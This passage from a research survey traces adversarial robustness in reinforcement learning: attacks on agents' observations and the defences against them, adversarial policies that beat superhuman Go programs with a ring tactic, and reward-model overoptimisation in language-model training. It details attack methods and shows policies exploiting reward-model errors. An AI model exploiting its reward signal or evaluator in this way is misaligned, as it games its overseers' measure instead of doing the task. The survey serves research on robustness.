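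| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Training varies from run to run, so Zhang and colleagues trained both the ordinary and penalised versions at least 15 times per robot. Most of the penalised agents were more robust than the ordinary ones. Surprisingly, the adversarially trained agents in the middle column could hardly do the task, although adversarial training is the most successful defence for classifiers. But the attack used in this training was weak. It looked for the reading to which the agent's value network gave the lowest value, and, as Zhang and colleagues explain, such a reading need not make the agent act badly. The result is evidence against that attack, but not necessarily against adversarial training of agents in general.

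On Atari games the penalty worked even better. When an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255, an ordinary DQN's score fell from a perfect 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Penalised agents scored 21 in Pong and 30 in Freeway, with or without the attack. The method could also prove that no change within this limit would alter the agent's action for every frame in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of frames in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner.

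If a classifier's predictions are proved robust on 98.4% of test images, and those predictions are correct, its robust accuracy is at least 98.4%. The same proof rate guarantees much less for an agent. If the unproved frames fell independently, the agent would have only a 45% chance of getting through 50 frames without meeting one. A changed action at such a frame could also lead to states in which nobody has checked the policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed return is impossible to obtain for most RL tasks.

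### Learning the strongest attack

The attacks in these tests chose each false reading by looking at a single step. A stronger attacker would plan ahead and accept readings that do no immediate harm but lead the agent towards trouble. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), members of the same group pointed out that planning such an attack is itself an RL problem. Once the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the false reading $\hat{s}$, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the next state follows the probabilities

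$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Any RL algorithm can then train the attacker. The algorithm only needs to run the agent and doesn't need the gradients of the agent's network. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the learned attackers made the robot run backwards, which gave it a large negative return. Earlier strong attacks had made it stop, which left it with a small positive return.

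Zhang and colleagues also separated two weaknesses that earlier experiments had mixed together: the network can overreact to small changes in its input, and the plan itself can depend on exact readings. To isolate the second, they computed the best policy for a small grid with a table instead of a neural network, and let the attacker shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap. Smoothing a network does not fix this weakness, but an agent that remembers earlier observations and actions can do better because it can use them to work out where it really is. They therefore alternated between training a policy with memory and training an attacker, much as in RARL. In some of the four environments, the resulting agents withstood strong attacks better than agents trained with only the smoothness penalty, and combining the two defences gave the best results.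 Adversarial training can evidently work for agents if the attacker is good enough.

Defending decisions made in sequence also takes more computation. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) timed several defences on HalfCheetah. Compared with ordinary PPO, training took 1.9 times as long with the smoothness penalty, 2.1 times as long with a learned attacker, and 3.9 times as long with a later variant of the learned-attacker method.

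Agents differ most from classifiers in how they are tested. PGD attacks a classifier with a few dozen gradient steps per image, while a learned attack on an agent requires a new training run, whose success depends on settings such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained one type of attacker with 432 settings against six defences. The best settings against one defence were mostly not the best against another, so a tester who reuses old settings can conclude that an agent is robust when the attack was badly tuned. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier papers had typically used between 30 and about 200. Evaluating six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment, or more than five days on a 64-core machine, not counting the search for good settings.

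Some older defences did badly in this test. On Walker2d, agents with the smoothness penalty earned 6,129 normally but only 401 against the worst attacker. In 2020, with the same limit on the attack, the figures were 4,912 and 2,468. Stronger attacks may not explain the whole drop, because the software and training settings differ between the two papers. On Hopper, the worst-case results were similar in both. Andam and colleagues' new method earned 2,155 on Walker2d against the worst attacker. However, they chose the settings for all the methods by testing candidates on the full set of attackers that they then used for the final results, so all of their scores are probably somewhat too high.

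Defending an agent is therefore harder than defending a classifier in several ways. This difficulty explains slow progress better than it explains a shortage of papers, because classifier robustness was also a hard problem and still led to thousands of papers. A hard problem can attract researchers if experiments are quick, but RL experiments are slow. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues, who had proved some of the hardest results about RL robustness, wrote that it received less attention because RL had not been widely deployed, rather than attributing this to its difficulty.

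### Robust classifiers or hidden gradients

Weak attacks can make classifiers look robust too. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by RL instead of supervised learning. The network guesses a label, half the time at random, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the RL-trained network kept 56% accuracy, compared with 5% for the supervised one. On unaltered images, it was only about two points less accurate than the supervised network.

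Most of the advantage disappeared under other attacks. The improved version of PGD that begins AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, cut accuracy to 16.7% for the RL network and 15.4% for the supervised network. The Square attack, which changes random patches of the image and uses no gradients, cut both to about 12%. Altered images computed on the supervised network cut the RL network's accuracy to 8%, while images computed on the RL network itself left it at 49%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. The reverse result shows that harmful changes exist but the network's gradients don't lead the attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018.

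Zou and colleagues found that successive gradient steps of the attack pointed in nearly the same direction on the supervised network, but were smaller and often pointed in opposing directions on the RL network, so the attack made little progress there. They accept that RL training alone does not remove the vulnerability, but still count the harder search for adversarial examples as a practical benefit. That benefit is small if an attacker can train a supervised network on the same data and use its adversarial examples against the RL network.

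The paper's second result is stronger. Networks that combined RL with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under the Square attack, compared with 20% for supervised adversarial training. Hidden gradients cannot directly explain this gap, because the Square attack does not use gradients. But RL training ran for 2,000 passes over the data and supervised training for 100. The supervised baseline was also weak, since it did no better under PGD than a network with no defence. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of training and a stronger adversarial training procedure.

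These experiments involve a single decision per image, so they do not show that RL agents are robust. But hidden gradients can also distort tests of agents. Zhang and colleagues had warned that attacks guided by an agent's value network fail when that network's gradients are uninformative. Learned attackers avoid this problem because they do not need those gradients.

### Shared tests arrive late

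Researchers who study classifiers have had a shared check against such mistakes since October 2020, when RobustBench began ranking defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Comparable tools for RL came later, with a benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues in 2024 and Robust Gymnasium in 2025. RoAd-RL, RobustRLlib and a library by Andam and colleagues appeared in 2026.

Research groups built on one another's code. Andam and colleagues found an error in one of the search methods in the code for the smoothness penalty, and found that later projects that reused the code had the same error. The code for another defence left out a component that its paper describes. Faults like these make it hard to tell whether a new method is better or just has better code.

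RoAd-RL tests defences that filter an agent's observations without retraining it. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of six agents, three attacks or none, and seven filters or none. Some filters did far more harm than the attacks. A spacecraft lander trained with DQN kept 0.79 of its normal score under a one-step attack. It kept 0.55 when a filter rounded its observations to 16 levels. With a detector that replaces suspicious readings with the last trusted one, its score fell to −2.02, probably because a falling lander's readings change quickly even without an attack, so the detector leaves it steering by old information.

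These results cover only filters, because RoAd-RL does not yet include adversarial training or smoothness penalties. The program also computes the attacks for the agent without its filter, so they are not adaptive. The filters that seemed to help, such as averaging recent observations, might do worse against an attacker who takes them into account.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared trained defences on a larger scale. The library, released in October 2026, contains 17 robust methods, including RARL and training with learned attackers, and six standard ones. Its tests cover 273 combinations of disturbance and strength, including delays and changed camera images as well as altered forces and sensor readings. The main comparison used 14 of the robust methods and all six standard ones in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with five training seeds each. The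 paper cites RoAd-RL, Robust Gymnasium and the benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues, which suggests the field is becoming a little less fragmented.

The lack of a shared benchmark explains the quality of the evidence better than it explains the difference in paper counts. Without common tests, a defence from 2020 could keep its reputation for years before anyone tried thousands of attackers on it. But robustness research on classifiers began to grow rapidly around 2017, about three years before RobustBench, when researchers had common datasets and attack software such as Foolbox, first presented that year. Causation may also run the other way, since people are more likely to build a benchmark once a field has many methods to compare.

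### Attacks and natural changes

Defences against worst-case attacks may also fail to help with ordinary disturbances, or even make agents more sensitive to them. Ezgi Korkmaz reported in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) that adversarially trained Atari agents could do worse than ordinary ones when the image changed in natural ways, such as blurring or a change in brightness. This can happen because adversarial training teaches an agent to ignore only changes within a small limit per pixel. Blurring or rotating an image changes many pixels by much more than that, so the training is a poor guide to how the agent will respond.

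Later work on defences has not really answered this criticism. Andam and colleagues mention Korkmaz's research in one sentence on related work, and their main experiments use only attacks. Chen and colleagues come closest to answering it. In their tests, the robust methods scored higher on average than the standard ones at every level of disturbance, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Among the online methods, one that trains against attacks on observations did best both when observations changed and when the agent's actions were altered. This suggests that adversarial training does not always make agents more fragile. But most of these tests used simulated robots with numerical sensor readings, so they do not contradict Korkmaz's results on Atari images.

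The advantage of the robust methods shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, where both groups did much worse. Part of this advantage may come from the standard algorithms that the robust methods build on, because the two groups use different mixes of these algorithms. Methods did not reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed for. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances in two tasks, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores.

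One of their experiments supports Korkmaz's broader point that a limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of robustness. A robot whose controller works from camera images and written instructions had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the image by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the image seven times as much as the blur did and had almost no effect on performance.

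Another experiment shows that even a good score under disturbance can hide a failure. Two controllers for opening a drawer both scored 99.6% on the task, but one stayed within the robot's joint safety limits in 84% of its runs and the other in none.

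## Opponents that defeat superhuman game players, 2019–2026

To test defences, researchers usually built attackers that could tamper with an agent's sensors or push its body. An opponent in a competitive game can attack without these powers, because its ordinary moves already change what the agent sees. Game-playing agents also seemed the most likely to be robust without any special defence. Developers usually train them by self-play, in which an agent plays millions of games against copies of itself. When one copy finds a weakness, the other loses games and learns to remove it, so an agent that becomes superhuman through self-play should have few weaknesses left. If that were true, making agents more capable would also make them robust, and RL researchers would have had a good reason not to study robustness separately.

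### What self-play guarantees

Theory supports this belief up to a point. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers measure an agent's weakness by its exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v.$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent that plays strategy $\pi'$ against the agent's strategy $\pi$, and $v$ is the payoff that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that picks each option equally often has an exploitability of 0. Two players who do this are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain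 by changing strategy. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium.

Self-play can fail to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns only to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever settling. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would confine the problem to weak players. Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, too many to compute an agent's exploitability exactly, but researchers can find a lower bound by training an opponent that beats the agent.

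### Winning without standing up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained such opponents for simulated robots. The games included a football penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game in which one humanoid tries to reach a finish line while another tries to stop it. Another team had already trained the players by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a shared activity such as driving. For example, a driver who always avoids collisions has to give way to one who doesn't care about them.

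They froze the player they wanted to beat, the victim, and trained an adversary against it. As in the learned attacks on observations, the frozen victim becomes part of the attacker's environment, so an ordinary RL algorithm can train the adversary. The adversary needs to observe only the victim's actions, not the inside of its network. Freezing the victim is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

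In the running game, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's joints with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of its games, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw. This was much like the altered images of 2017, except that the adversary used only body positions that are possible in the game. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in running and sumo. They won 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout, where a kicker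 can simply miss.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than an ordinary opponent. It won much less often against four-legged sumo robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint readings, 15 instead of 24, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a humanoid, which could explain the difference too.

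Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only on the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker, and one trained on a mixture of the two lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, up from 48%. When Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the original adversary had, but by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Retraining had apparently made the runners somewhat harder to confuse.

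### A ring of stones

The humanoids played below human level, so their weaknesses might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

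The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It chose moves with a tree search that used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore has to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but does not need to see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first played an early version from KataGo's training history. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

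The first adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the stray stones meant that the larger territory didn't count. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A human player would have said that KataGo was winning, so these wins are weak evidence of a flaw in its play. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

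The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a real error in its play. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and doesn't try to save it until it is too late. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original.

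KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not improve its results, which suggests that it was not winning by looking further ahead.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern that should have faded at this level of skill. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the error before.

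Other Go programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such programs. Stronger evidence comes from Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, who learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs with the same kind of attack.

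### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tried to build a Go program that could resist such attacks. They expected Go to be an easy case because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game a player gives up nothing in principle by becoming robust. The target was also clear, since novices can learn to defend a ring after a short explanation.

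Go has no counterpart to the limit on pixel changes used in image classification, so researchers had to define robustness in other ways. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an opponent that beats it should take a great deal of compute, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already started on the first defence in December 2022, when he made 0.08% of the self-play games begin from hand-written positions containing rings. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

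The third tested whether convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use these networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

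The table gives the share of games that the adversaries won. The visits are those of the defending program.

| Defence | Earlier attacks | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions | 0% for the original adversary | December 2023 network: 65% at 4,096 visits. May 2024 network: 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | Last adversary of the nine rounds: 42% at 65,536 visits. Separately trained adversary: 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
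| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All of these new attacks use a ring. Even the separately trained adversary arrived at a ring attack, though it started from an early version that did not yet attack rings and played no part in the nine rounds. But it failed against deeper search, whereas the original adversary had quickly extended its success to higher visit counts, so the nine rounds did have some benefit.

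Another weakness of the December 2023 network is that it can be led to give away two stones for nothing. An adversary trained with 6% of the network's training compute exploited this to win 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo plays as if it could take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, KataGo's developer described this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why more search fixes it more easily. The rule almost never matters in real games. He found that switching the rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions, although the network receives the rule as an input.

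The same comment explains why the weakness against rings is so hard to fix. Rings differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect, in the state of the group inside, and in whether they are racing to capture another group. The number of combinations is enormous, and an adversary needs to find only one that works. Self-play covers the equivalent situations for ordinary groups fairly well, but it rarely produces rings, and the network does not generalize enough from what it has learned. A person who understands that a ring can be captured like any other group can apply this to every ring.

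Self-play may be part of the cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent can get stuck when its only opponent evaluates positions the same way it does. If both copies evaluate rings as safe, neither will try to capture one, so no loss ever corrects the mistake.

### Fixed attacks are cheap to stop

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack, one that does not change in response to the defence, takes much less compute than finding it. In the nine rounds, searching for attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. They infer that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. That would require either much faster ways to find attacks or a network that learns more from each one. If rings vary as much as KataGo's developer describes, collecting attacks one by one is unlikely to be enough unless the network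 also generalises better.

The ratio of 18 to one also affects how to interpret the attackers' use of compute. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary from the last of the nine rounds used 26% as much compute as its victim, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. But the victim's total includes KataGo's original training, which made it good at Go. Attackers still have the advantage, because they need only one attack that the defender fails to stop.

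*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay responding to the original attack, asked whether KataGo had a few errors that developers could correct or an endless supply. The defences tried so far suggest that it has endless variations on one error, plus at least one unrelated error.

### How far the Go results reach

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attack is not limited to KataGo. Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent that beat a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. The robot results show that the problem also arises outside board games, though only in agents of modest skill. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) adds MADRID, which looks for situations in which a multi-agent policy fails and does not need to train an opponent. Whether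 other training methods would do better remains untested. Programs for poker and Stratego use algorithms that aim more directly at an equilibrium, and some agents for the video game StarCraft trained against a league of varied opponents. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both consider such methods promising.

Another doubt concerns the attacker's access to the victim. Training the adversary required unlimited queries to a fixed copy of the victim. Anyone can get such a copy of an open-source program, or of a commercial one that runs on the buyer's computer. The operator of an online service could limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns of play or keep updating the program, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind. Such measures would have done little against Pelrine, who had no special access to the bot on the public server. An attacker can develop a method on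 an open program and use it against a closed one, at least if the two share a weakness that a person can understand.

Compute limits both attackers and defenders. The ring adversary took 2,223 days of processing on a single V100 graphics chip, or about six years, which is beyond most individuals. When Wang and colleagues retrained it against a KataGo network from May 2023, it took another 1,155 chip-days to reach a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, which was more compute per percentage point than against the undefended program. They think it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Defenders have not used much compute so far. The nine rounds used a far larger share of adversarial games and still left KataGo exploitable, but a well-funded developer could do much more.

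A match in July 2026 helps show whether KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he began each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the handicap at roughly 18 points and says KataGo had a 20-second limit for its calculations. Some analysts had expected a human to need six stones. The best human player still needed a head start to win by normal means, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and win with a ring. The versions and settings differed, so the two results do not give an exact figure for the gap between KataGo's average and worst-case play, but it is clearly very large.

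This comes close to directly refuting the belief that capability brings robustness, at least for self-play as developers have practised it. KataGo became far stronger than any human without learning something a novice can pick up in minutes. Adam Gleave, who worked on the robot study and both Go studies, has predicted that robustness will keep lagging behind capability.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

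Some researchers still suspect that the network's design is to blame. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers to build a network called ResTNet. The original adversary played 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. It won 70% of these games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. ResTNet also played better ordinary Go.

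Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet against an old attack. They did not train a new adversary against it, and they left other adversarial strategies to future work. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer also looked safe against the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of games, but a retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time.

Both networks in Ju and colleagues' experiment learned from a million games between strong human players rather than from self-play. The convolutional baseline still misjudged rings badly, so self-play cannot be the whole cause. Rings are presumably rare in human games too. If so, the more general problem is that networks learn little about situations that are rare in their training data.

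The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began switching its main training run to transformers in late August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The project gives greater strength and efficiency as its reasons for the change, and its announcements do not mention rings. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks. Their higher ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they are weak evidence of whether a ring would still beat them.

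## Reinforcement learning moves into language models, 2022–2026

While researchers were attacking and repairing KataGo, a Go program that few people depend on, companies made RL part of the training of chatbots and coding agents that hundreds of millions of people use. Low deployment therefore cannot explain why the robustness of RL still drew so little attention after 2022. Researchers had given that explanation in 2017 and again in 2020, and they may have been right about those years.

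### From human preferences to checkable answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then adapt it in further steps called post-training. From 2022, these steps usually included RL from human feedback. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the version of this method behind InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

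In this version, developers first fine-tune the model by supervised learning on answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the standard assumption is that a person prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

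People therefore prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. Finally, an RL algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The prompt is the observation, the language model is the policy and the score is the reward.

In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a reward model, because a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. This is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) credits it with most of the recent progress in models that reason step by step. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL. By late 2026,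 *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) called RL a standard stage of training. In December, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, confirmed that outside evaluators were examining the company's largest RL run so far (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026).

According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Not every part of these systems comes from RL, but RL is now widely used.

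The tasks have also changed. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the model received one prompt and gave one answer, which, like a classifier's output, had no effect on the next input. A coding agent opens files, runs commands and reads the results, so an early mistake changes what it sees later. Ross and colleagues found in 2010 that their kart driver had trouble recovering from its mistakes, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in long tasks as a weakness of leading systems.

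### Optimising a reward model as an attack on it

A reward model is trained with supervised learning, using only the kinds of answers that the language model was giving when people compared them. RL then changes the language model's answers, which creates a distribution shift for the reward model. RL steers this shift toward answers that score highly, whether or not they are good.

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used on classifiers and the task of an RL algorithm have nearly the same form:

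$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat{r}(x,y)\big] \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le K.$$

The left side shows an attacker searching for a harmful change $\delta$ to an image. The right side shows an RL algorithm searching for a policy $\pi$ whose answers get a high score $\hat{r}$ from the reward model. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and the policy may move only a limited Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $K$ from the starting model $\pi_0$. Common RL algorithms use the reward model's scores but not its gradients, like an attacker who can query a classifier without access to its internals.

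The comparison is not exact, because the search can do harm without anyone intending it. The search also improves the answers, rather than only exploiting errors in the reward model, since a high score is often deserved, at least early in training.

Gao and colleagues measured the combined result of the two effects. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model as well. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

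For RL, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimisation pays off at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the errors of the reward model eat into the gain. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve gives these values:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | Gold score $R(d)$ |
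|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the slope is zero, and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is lost once the model is about 2.7 times as far from its starting point as it was at the peak. The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. A developer without a gold model sees only the proxy score, which does not show where the peak is.

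Language models could be optimised further against larger reward models before the gold score fell. Increasing the reward model's size lowered $\beta$ but had almost no effect on $\alpha$. If $\beta$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from $d = 2.7$ to 4.5 and the highest gold score would rise by about a third. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 it was hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

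Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that the reward model scores 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Choosing answers with higher reward-model scores would therefore still raise the expected gold score, though only by half as much. Since the gold score fell, either the noise has a different distribution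 or optimisation leads to answers that the reward model systematically misjudges. Such misjudged answers would be close to adversarial examples.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation can also happen without RL. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The gold score again rose and then fell, following the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. This formula, fitted to results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

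Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the human comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the RL curve fitted those methods too. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the RL curve may not mean much. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, and correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

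How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much people's judgements reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average gain can be no more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 8.7, so moving further than $K = 8.7$ cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 12%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If it holds for human judgements too, collecting more of them is a slow way to make a reward model robust.

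Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence that pessimism and groups of reward models reduce the damage. One such method trains several reward models and uses the lowest score. This is the worst-case planning of 2005 with a handful of networks as the uncertainty set.

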